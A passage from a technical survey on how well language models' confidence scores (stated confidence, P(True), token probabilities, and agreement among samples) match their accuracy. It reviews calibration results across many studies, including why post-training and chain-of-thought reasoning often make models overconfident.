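Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, gave 11 models ten versions of the same instructions and found that confidence changed little. On SciQ and PopQA, the standard deviation across wordings was 0.05 to 0.07 for sequence likelihood (a score based on token probabilities) and P(True), and at most 0.02 for stated confidence. All ten versions told the model to be concise, which may explain the apparent conflict with Kim and Kang's result. Kim and Kang also found much smaller changes between prompts that both asked for a short answer. Confidence therefore seems fairly stable under small changes of wording, but not when an instruction about the form of the answer is added or removed.

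Xia and colleagues also measured calibration and ranking, averaged over the models:

| Score | ECE, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Sequence likelihood, P(True) and stated confidence were all much worse calibrated on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, than on SciQ. But sequence likelihood and P(True) were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on PopQA. So a model can give lower scores to the obscure facts it gets wrong and still score them far too high. Stated confidence ranked answers worst on both tests.

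A confidence score should also change when the answer does. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more a score varied between answers with different meanings than between rewordings of one answer. For stated confidence, the difference was only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for sequence likelihood and P(True).

Kim and Kang reached a similar result by inserting an answer into the model's reply and letting it write only the probability. On average, the models gave the reference answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 46% of cases the two got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, such as the reference answer to a different question, which got 0.183 on average. Wording could matter more than correctness.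 On TriviaQA, replacing one correct form of an answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114.

These models' stated confidence may reflect how hard the question looks more than how good the answer is. Standard measures can miss this. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer a confidence equal to the chance of getting that question right, without using the answer itself. The AUROC was 0.83 and the ECE was 0.01. Such confidence scores would help decide which questions to send to a person, but they couldn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

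### Model size and reasoning

Tao and colleagues compared 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The models wrote a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Here are the results for six of them:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25% | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.526 | 0.570 |
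| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.361 | 0.366 | 0.599 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.689 | 0.688 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.790 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 0.055 | Not available | 0.776 | Not available |

Larger models generally did better on both measures, but neither token probabilities nor stated confidence was consistently better calibrated. Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) for Grok 3, but token probabilities had the lower ECE for GPT-4.1, even though the two models had similar accuracy.

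Some of the improvement in ECE comes from accuracy alone. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average stated confidence was about 97% for GPT-4.1 and about 96% for Google's small Gemma 3 1B, which got 17.5% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.782. GPT-4.1 was better calibrated than Gemma because it was right more often. Grok 3 stated less confidence than either, about 86% on average.

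Tao and colleagues also had a second language model read each response, without the stated number, and estimate confidence from hedging words such as "probably". Averaged over all 80 models, this gave better calibration and ranking than either token probabilities or stated confidence. Part of its advantage with small models was an artifact, because these models often failed to follow the instructions and the second model gave low confidence to their malformed responses, many of which were wrong. The results also exclude 17% of responses on average because of extraction failures.

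In the Qwen3 family, both measures improved after post-training and again with reasoning switched on. Reasoning may help because a model that states its confidence afterwards can take into account any doubts it has written down, even though reasoning can make token probabilities a weaker guide to accuracy.

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested how the length of a model's reasoning affects its stated confidence. The study used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 270 math and factual questions. When the model tried to stop early, a program added "Wait," to make it continue. With no reasoning, stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. With the longest reasoning, the AUROC reached 0.88.

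Better answers explain at most part of this improvement. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. But calibration remained poor. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the model's confidence still averaged about 80% on wrong answers, compared with 95% on right ones.

A separate model that read only the reasoning produced very similar confidence scores. Podolak and Verma concluded that the original model had no hidden estimate of its own confidence and was summarizing the alternatives it had written down. The experiment supports the claim about summarizing, but a model might still hold information about correctness that it cannot put into words, which is what probes are meant to detect.

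### Frontier models

Recent models can state fairly well-calibrated confidence on some tests. ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, used 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them designed to be unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid. The ECE was 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 200 questions, even a perfectly calibrated method that spread its confidence evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance, so these errors may be mostly noise. A human volunteer scored 0.053, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, at 0.344. The prompt also told models that 25% meant a random guess, a hint that can't be given for open-ended questions.

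GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, did worse on a test of agents answering questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, so its stated confidence was little help in finding the errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. It was close to calibrated in the test's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one.

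The largest calibration errors come from tests designed to make models fail. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert questions, about a quarter of them multiple choice. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models failed or answered no better than chance. Scale AI reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bins. It gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does and is never lower than ECE for the same bins.

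In August 2025, these errors ranged from 34% to 89%, while accuracy ranged from about 3% to 25%. Low accuracy explains much of this. But two models with almost the same accuracy, 20.3% and 21.6%, had errors of 34% and 72%. The first model's average stated confidence can't have been above about 54%, so it did state lower confidence than the second. Scale AI had noted in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had much lower errors than earlier models.

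Accuracy on this test has since risen to 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 44.5%. Calibration error could therefore be lower than in 2025 simply because models answer more questions correctly, even if their stated confidence hasn't changed.

Calibration error also differs from how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. On AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, the "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so out of 100 questions it got 54 right and about 40 wrong and left six unanswered. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, so it got 43 right and about 33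 wrong and left 24 unanswered. When they did answer, both models were right about 57% of the time. A model that guessed on every question and stated 57% confidence each time could be perfectly calibrated despite a high hallucination rate.

A model can also forecast its success before it has an answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, which gives a skill score of about −2.8 and means the forecasts were far less accurate than a constant prediction of 10.3%.

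The model still tended to give higher forecasts to the problems it settled, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1, so this tendency is much less certain than the forecasts' overconfidence.

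## When does agreement among samples equal the chance of being right?

The scores in the last section rate a single answer, whereas sample agreement measures how much a model's answers vary when it attempts the same question many times. For base models that answer directly, an answer's share of the votes often matches its chance of being right, so that an answer with 70% of the votes is right 70% of the time. The reason is not obvious, because counting votes involves no check against the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues have a partly proved explanation, which also helps explain why agreement is a poor guide in other settings.

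### Turning samples into a score

Suppose a model attempts a math problem ten times and gets 42 seven times, 40 twice and 38 once. Its agreement is 7/10, or 0.7, however the other three votes fall. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, compared agreement with four formulas that use the rest of the votes:

- **First-second distance** subtracts the runner-up's share from the leader's: 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.
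- **Distinct answers** counts how many different answers appear, divides by the number of samples and subtracts the result from 1: 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.
- **Pairwise comparison** takes the leader's share of the votes against each rival in turn and multiplies those shares: 7/9 × 7/8 = 0.68.
- **Normalized entropy** measures how spread out the votes are. Their entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. The highest possible value for ten samples is ln 10 = 2.30, when all ten differ, so the confidence is 1 − 0.80/2.30 = 0.65.

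Huang and colleagues normalize entropy differently. They divide by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, here ln 3, which gives 0.27 for the same votes. Three ways of splitting ten votes show how much the formula matters:

| Score | 7, 2, 1 | 7, 3 | 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| First-second distance | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Distinct answers | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
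| Pairwise comparison | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Entropy, divided by log of samples | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Entropy, divided by log of distinct answers | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The two versions of entropy rank the three splits in opposite orders. The choice of formula also has a large effect on real data. Using the same samples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found an ECE of 0.081 with agreement and 0.291 with their version of entropy.

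Agreement is the only one of these scores that directly estimates a probability, namely the chance that the model gives the same answer when sampled again. The estimate is slightly too high because the same samples determine both which answer is most common and what its share is. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one gets an average of 62% of ten samples and 56% of 50, although its true share is 50%.

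*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes this bias by using half the samples to pick the answer and the other half to measure its share. Across five commercial models and three sets of questions, this lowered the ECE in all 15 combinations, but only by 0.006 to 0.020.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can usually match math answers exactly by extracting the final number or expression from each attempt, removing formatting differences and comparing the results. It still needs rules for equivalent forms, since otherwise it would count 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

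Exact matching can understate agreement when answers are in words. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and replies "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. Exact matching gives an agreement of 0.4, but grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.7.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed grouping replies by meaning in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues popularized the resulting measure, semantic entropy, in 2024. Two replies go in the same group if each implies the other. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are therefore grouped together, while "in April 1912" and "in 1912" stay apart because only the first implies the second. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the replies. In the Canberra example it is 0.61, compared with 1.09 if each wording counts separately.

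Nakkiran and colleagues use the language model Qwen3 14B to shorten replies and, for questions outside math, to group the answers. Given the question and two short answers, it determines whether the answers agree. It isn't given the reference answer, so the confidence can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

When agreement is used as confidence, counting two different answers as the same raises the confidence, and counting two versions of the same answer as different lowers it. A model can therefore be calibrated under one way of grouping answers and miscalibrated under another.

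### Why training on text could calibrate agreement

Nakkiran and colleagues define semantic confidence as the total probability a model gives to all wordings of its most likely answer. Agreement over many samples estimates this probability. The probability is calibrated if it matches how often that answer is right.

The explanation starts with the loss that developers minimize when they train a base model. For each text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that text. Suppose that whenever a model's top answer has a probability of 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. The part of the average loss that depends on how the model divides probability between the top answer and everything else is:

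−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

The model could multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.64 and rescale all its probabilities to add up to 1. That would lower the top answer from 0.7 to 0.6, and the loss would fall:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

So this miscalibrated model could reduce its loss with a simple adjustment that depends only on its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment would lower its expected loss, a condition they call local loss optimality. The theorem holds for any model, any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions.

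They also proved an approximate version, in which such adjustments can reduce a nearly calibrated model's loss only slightly. The reduction is roughly proportional to the square of the calibration error. In the example, a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy adds 0.023 to the loss, but a gap of 0.02 would add about 0.001. Training therefore puts much less pressure on small errors than on large ones.

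Despite this equivalence, real models may still be miscalibrated, because training might not find the adjustment. A model writes one token at a time, and many first tokens can lead to the same answer. To make "Canberra" less likely, the model has to change the probability of each first token according to how likely that token is to lead to "Canberra".

A second theorem gives the rule for doing this. Let m be the multiplier for the top answer, here 0.64, and let g be the chance that the reply will end with the top answer if it continues with a given token. The model multiplies that token's probability by 1 + (m − 1) × g and then rescales. For a model that starts its reply with one of three tokens, the rule gives:

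| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending with "Canberra" (g) | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.476 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.257 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.267 |

Applying the same rule to every later token brings the total probability of "Canberra" to exactly 0.6. The arithmetic is easy for a neural network if it can work out g. The forecast may be difficult, because even before the first token the model must predict how often it will end up with its top answer. This does not require identifying the correct answer.

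This leads to the testable claim that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can easily learn to predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. Learning to do this easily is plausible for a question about the capital of Australia, but much less so for a problem that takes 20 steps of algebra.

Some steps in this argument are much better supported than others:

| Step | Status |
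|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss | Proved |
| If a model can forecast its top answer at each token, a small extra computation is enough to make the adjustment | Proved, but training might not find that computation |
| Training leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a similar but weaker result |
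| A base model is calibrated if it can easily predict its spread of answers before writing | Conjectured from the other steps and supported by experiments |

The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, because the training text may repeat the misconceptions it tests. The argument covers only the top answer. If a model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, it does not follow that "Sydney" has a 30% chance of being right.

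### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, most of them with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on GSM8K, TriviaQA, SimpleQA and OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of mostly competition-level problems that a language model derived from MATH. For each question, they gave the model five worked examples and drew 50 samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The examples led it to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or, on the math problems only, after a chain of thought. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, using a fixed width of 0.05 to make the results easier to compare with ordinary ECE.

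On all four datasets, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.017 to 0.031. Direct answers to competition problems are often wrong, and these models were calibrated because their answers also varied a lot, which kept agreement low.

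Model size made little difference. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A model that gets most questions wrong can still be well calibrated, as long as its answers vary on the questions it tends to get wrong. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but they measured confidence by the probability of the next token.

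The researchers also tested whether it matters how predictable a model's final answer is from the question alone. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior. They trained it to give, immediately after the question, the final answer that the original model would have reached in its usual way. The adapter learned from the original model's own samples, right or wrong, so this check requires no answer key.

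Across 15 combinations of model and answer style, calibration error was low when the model's answers to 2,000 GSM8K problems were predictable, meaning that the adapters matched them well. Most of the unpredictable combinations used a chain of thought, so some other effect of reasoning could explain part of the pattern. But the smallest model was both unpredictable and poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences without reasoning.

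### What post-training changes

The theory applies only to models trained to predict text. Much post-training instead rewards responses that people prefer or that a program marks as correct, which favors a different distribution of answers.

Suppose a model faces many questions on which its leading answer is right 70% of the time and its second answer is right the other 30%. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, but if it always gives the leading answer, it is right 70% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes agreement among samples towards 100%, while the loss used to train base models is lowest when agreement is 70%.

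Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this kind of reward concentrates all of a model's probability on one correct response. They prove that such a model earns the highest possible reward. But a model that divided its probability among several correct responses would earn just as much.

They also trained Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, by rewarding correct math answers. On the 2024 AIME problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, a small change for a test with so few problems. They didn't measure agreement among samples, but samples would usually agree more when a model concentrates its probability on fewer responses.

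In the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. After post-training, the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.49 to 0.95 on OpenMathInstruct-2 when they answered directly. An overconfident model can have an error of 0.95 only if its accuracy is about 5% or lower. Failures to extract the answers may partly explain such low accuracy.

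A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B gives clearer evidence about the cause. The second version had further training to predict example responses, which uses the same kind of loss as the original training. The third also had direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The third was significantly miscalibrated, while the first two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one family of models. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute miscalibration to instruction tuning in general, whereas the 2025 version named reinforcement learning.

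*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also suggests that instruction tuning worsens calibration. This 2026 study compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally use added another 2.7 points to the ECE.

Commercial models show large errors too. Wang, Xiao and colleagues drew 50 samples per question from five of them and had GPT-5.4 group the answers by meaning. These are the results for ordinary agreement, without held-out samples:

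| Model | Accuracy, SimpleQA | ECE, SimpleQA | Accuracy, PopQA | ECE, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.20 | 40% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 51% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.18 | 51% | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning off | 23% | 0.36 | 41% | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.52 | 39% | 0.48 |

On SimpleQA, an average of 84% of Claude Opus 4.6's samples agreed, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time. GPT-5.4 was less accurate but better calibrated because its answers varied more, with an average agreement of at most 54%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the five models' calibration errors ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, and their accuracy ranged from 5% to 21%. The developers have not released base versions of most of these models, so it is impossible to measure how much of the error comes from post-training.

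### How a weak plurality can be nearly always right

Chain of thought harmed calibration on math even in base models. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base and post-trained versions of the same three sizes of Qwen3 had calibration errors of 0.10 to 0.23 when they reasoned first. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this because, although reasoning makes the final answer more accurate, a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict that answer before it begins.

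Unexpectedly, the base models' agreement understated their chance of being right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40% of its attempts and each of 12 different wrong answers in 5%. With 50 samples, the right answer gets about 20 votes and each wrong answer gets two or three. The right answer will get the most votes more than 99% of the time, but agreement will be only about 40%.

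In this example, 0.4 is a good estimate of the chance that one more attempt will succeed, but far too low an estimate of the chance that the winning answer is right. On a test full of such problems, the vote would almost always be right and the ECE would be about 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues found a milder version of this on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often won by a weak plurality.

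*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes how voting amplifies whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is right, the chance that voting will miss it falls exponentially as the number of samples grows. Voting amplifies a wrong answer in the same way when it is the most likely one, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found many such errors even where at least 80% of samples agreed.

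Reasoning can therefore make agreement too low or too high, depending on how errors are distributed. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K, like the base models, but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, possibly because their wrong answers were less scattered. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

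### The 2024 math studies

Two studies from 2024 had already measured the calibration of agreement on math, before there was a theory of when it should work. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, introduced the distinct-answers and pairwise formulas. They drew 16 samples with chain of thought from base and instruction-tuned models made by the company Mistral. The ECE on GSM8K was:

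| Score | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mixtral 8×7B | Mixtral 8×7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.394 | 0.414 | 0.178 | 0.233 |
| P(True) | 0.127 | 0.406 | 0.070 | 0.195 |
| Agreement | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.085 |
| Distinct answers | 0.092 | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.075 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.248 | 0.253 | 0.238 | 0.110 |

P(True) had a lower ECE than agreement for both base models, but agreement had a better Brier score for all four models. The researchers attribute P(True)'s low ECE for Mixtral to scores clustering in a few bins.

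The ranking of the three sampling scores by ECE fits the later finding of underconfidence. If agreement was already too low on GSM8K, a lower score would increase the error and a higher one would reduce it. Pairwise comparison, which can never be higher than agreement, had the largest ECE of the three for every model. The distinct-answers score, which is usually higher than agreement, had the smallest.

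The methods ranked differently on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math word problems. Agreement had an ECE of 0.035 to 0.114, compared with 0.228 to 0.350 for P(True). The distinct-answers score did much worse there, at 0.128 to 0.374, because the options limit how many different answers can appear. A model that guesses at random among five options can produce at most five distinct answers in 16 samples, which gives a confidence of at least 0.69.

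These studies also sampled at different temperatures. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, which raises agreement without changing what the model has learned. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, the more likely answer's share rises to 80% at a temperature of 0.6 and to 89% at 0.4. Wang, Song and colleagues used 0.6 for base models and 1.0 for instruction-tuned ones, while Huang and colleagues used 0.4. Lamb et al. (2025) found in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* that adjusting the temperature improved calibration on question-answering datasets when answers were grouped by meaning.

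Huang and colleagues tried to improve the samples themselves. In their method, Mirror-Consistency, a model answers one attempt at a time, and a program compares each new answer with the current majority. If they differ, the model examines the two solutions and writes a checklist of errors to avoid, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The researchers compared ten answers produced this way, which took 19 calls to the model, with 20 independent samples. They used the first 768 questions of each test. The ECE of agreement was:

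| Model and test | Independent samples | Mirror-Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.081 | 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, SVAMP | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Qwen-turbo, GSM8K | 0.154 | 0.102 |
| Qwen-turbo, SVAMP | 0.196 | 0.103 |

Three of the four improvements are substantial, but some of the gain comes from more accurate answers. On SVAMP, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen-turbo rose from 79.1% to 83.0%, which could account for up to 0.04 of the 0.09 fall in its ECE. Because each Mirror-Consistency attempt depends on earlier disagreements, the winning answer's share of attempts no longer estimates how often the model would give that answer on its own, so the theory for base models doesn't apply.

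## Why can a model agree with itself and still be wrong?

Repeated sampling reveals errors that change from one attempt to the next, such as slips in arithmetic, because the samples then give different answers. An error that the model makes every time produces no disagreement, so sampling can't reveal it. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It gives that answer in all ten samples, so its agreement is 100% even though every sample is wrong. Drawing more samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "Sydney".

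*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) gives an example from TriviaQA. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral 7B Instruct answered "Caerleon" in 29 of 30 samples and gave the right answer, "Blaenavon", once.

Common misconceptions are especially likely to cause such errors, because a model can learn them from its training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, with five samples per question. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones on average (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues noted in 2024 that confidently wrong answers are a separate problem from the one semantic entropy targets.

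### The same wrong answer in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's default answer and that answer is wrong. They compared how well several scores separate right answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that vary. These are the ranges of AUROC on TriviaQA for four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

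| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91–0.92 | 0.44–0.52 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.49–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.68–0.75 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. Entropy is lowest when all the samples agree, so it can't rate a self-consistent error as more uncertain than a right answer. The fall in P(True) and token probability is more informative, since neither measures agreement. P(True) still distinguished many of these errors from right answers, but token probability was often close to chance.

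Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, in tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, so comparing samples missed a growing share of the remaining errors. That share depends on the temperature, which was 0.5 in these tests. At a higher temperature, the samples would have disagreed on some of the self-consistent errors.

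Commercial models have the same problem with open-ended questions, as Claude Opus 4.6's confident errors on SimpleQA showed. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 10 to 50 and found that the ECE approached a limit well above zero, so taking more than 50 would hardly reduce it. With 50 samples, the ECE of agreement for all five models together was 0.32 on SimpleQA and 0.34 on PopQA.

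### GPT-4.1 on science and math

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding analyzed 265,000 samples collected by 53 students in a graduate computer science course. The students tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on 394 problems from GPQA Diamond and AIME. They drew 50 samples each time they tested a problem. Their assignments overlapped, so an average of 2.5 students tested each problem under the same conditions.

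Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement among samples and whether the most common answer was right. Zero means no relation, and a higher value means right answers tend to have more agreement. The correlation was always positive but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test.

On GPQA, GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement and the worst calibration:

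| Model | Average agreement | Accuracy | ECE | Share of answers with at least 80% agreement | Error rate of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

High agreement was only a weak sign that GPT-4.1 was right. It was wrong on 52% of all questions and on 48% of those where at least 80% of the samples agreed. In each row, the ECE nearly equals average agreement minus accuracy, so the models were overconfident at nearly every level of agreement.

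Chain of thought reduced mini's ECE mainly by raising its accuracy closer to its agreement, which stayed almost unchanged. Without chain of thought, mini had an average agreement of 0.80 and an accuracy of 52% on the same questions.

Many errors recurred when different students used different prompts. Ding counted a result as confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every student who tested them, and on 50% for at least one student. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

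Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation, stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate. Extra votes rarely overturn a strong majority, whether it is right or wrong.

The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 with mini on 48 GPQA questions, this time recording the versions and using a single prompt and 20 samples. Average agreement was again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, and both models answered 48% of the questions correctly. The ECE was 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for mini, but with so few questions that difference could be chance.

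Lucky guesses also weaken the relation between agreement and correctness on GPQA. Althoubi estimated that 53% of the right answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B were guesses, which limited the AUROC of any confidence score to 0.735. The AUROC for agreement was 0.605, which is still poor, but less so when compared with 0.735 than with a perfect score of 1.

### Agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 questions

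Ding also compared three confidence scores for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, along with a combined score that averaged their ranks:

| Score | Rank correlation with correctness | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence, average of ten | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Average of ranks | 0.30 | 0.13 |

No score was clearly best, because the 95% confidence interval for agreement's correlation ran from 0.05 to 0.57, a range that includes the correlations for all the other scores. The program could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions, so the row for stated confidence covers a different and probably easier set. On the AIME problems, it could extract one for only three of 50.

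The combined score's low ECE may be partly accidental. Ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, which is close to mini's accuracy on GPQA. On a test where mini got 90% right, the same method would look very underconfident.

### Fixed preferences for an answer

On multiple-choice tests, a model's samples can also agree because it favours a position in the list. To test this, Ding reordered the options at random, twice, for 48 GPQA questions, with each letter correct for 12 of them. The most common answer among the samples had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions with mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although it was correct a quarter of the time.

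Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A preference for certain letters doesn't explain this fall, because the original order also spread the right answers evenly across the letters. With only 48 questions, some of the fall may be due to chance.

If the answer options stay in the same order, a model's bias toward one position affects every sample in the same way and raises agreement. Changing the order between samples makes this bias show up as disagreement. This is easy to do, but it can't help when the model is biased toward the content of a wrong option.

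In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the students' data to test how much wrong agreement comes from stable preferences of either kind. For each question, they held out one set of 50 samples and used the other sets to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. When the most common answer was wrong, the simulated agreement was 81% to 93% of the real agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

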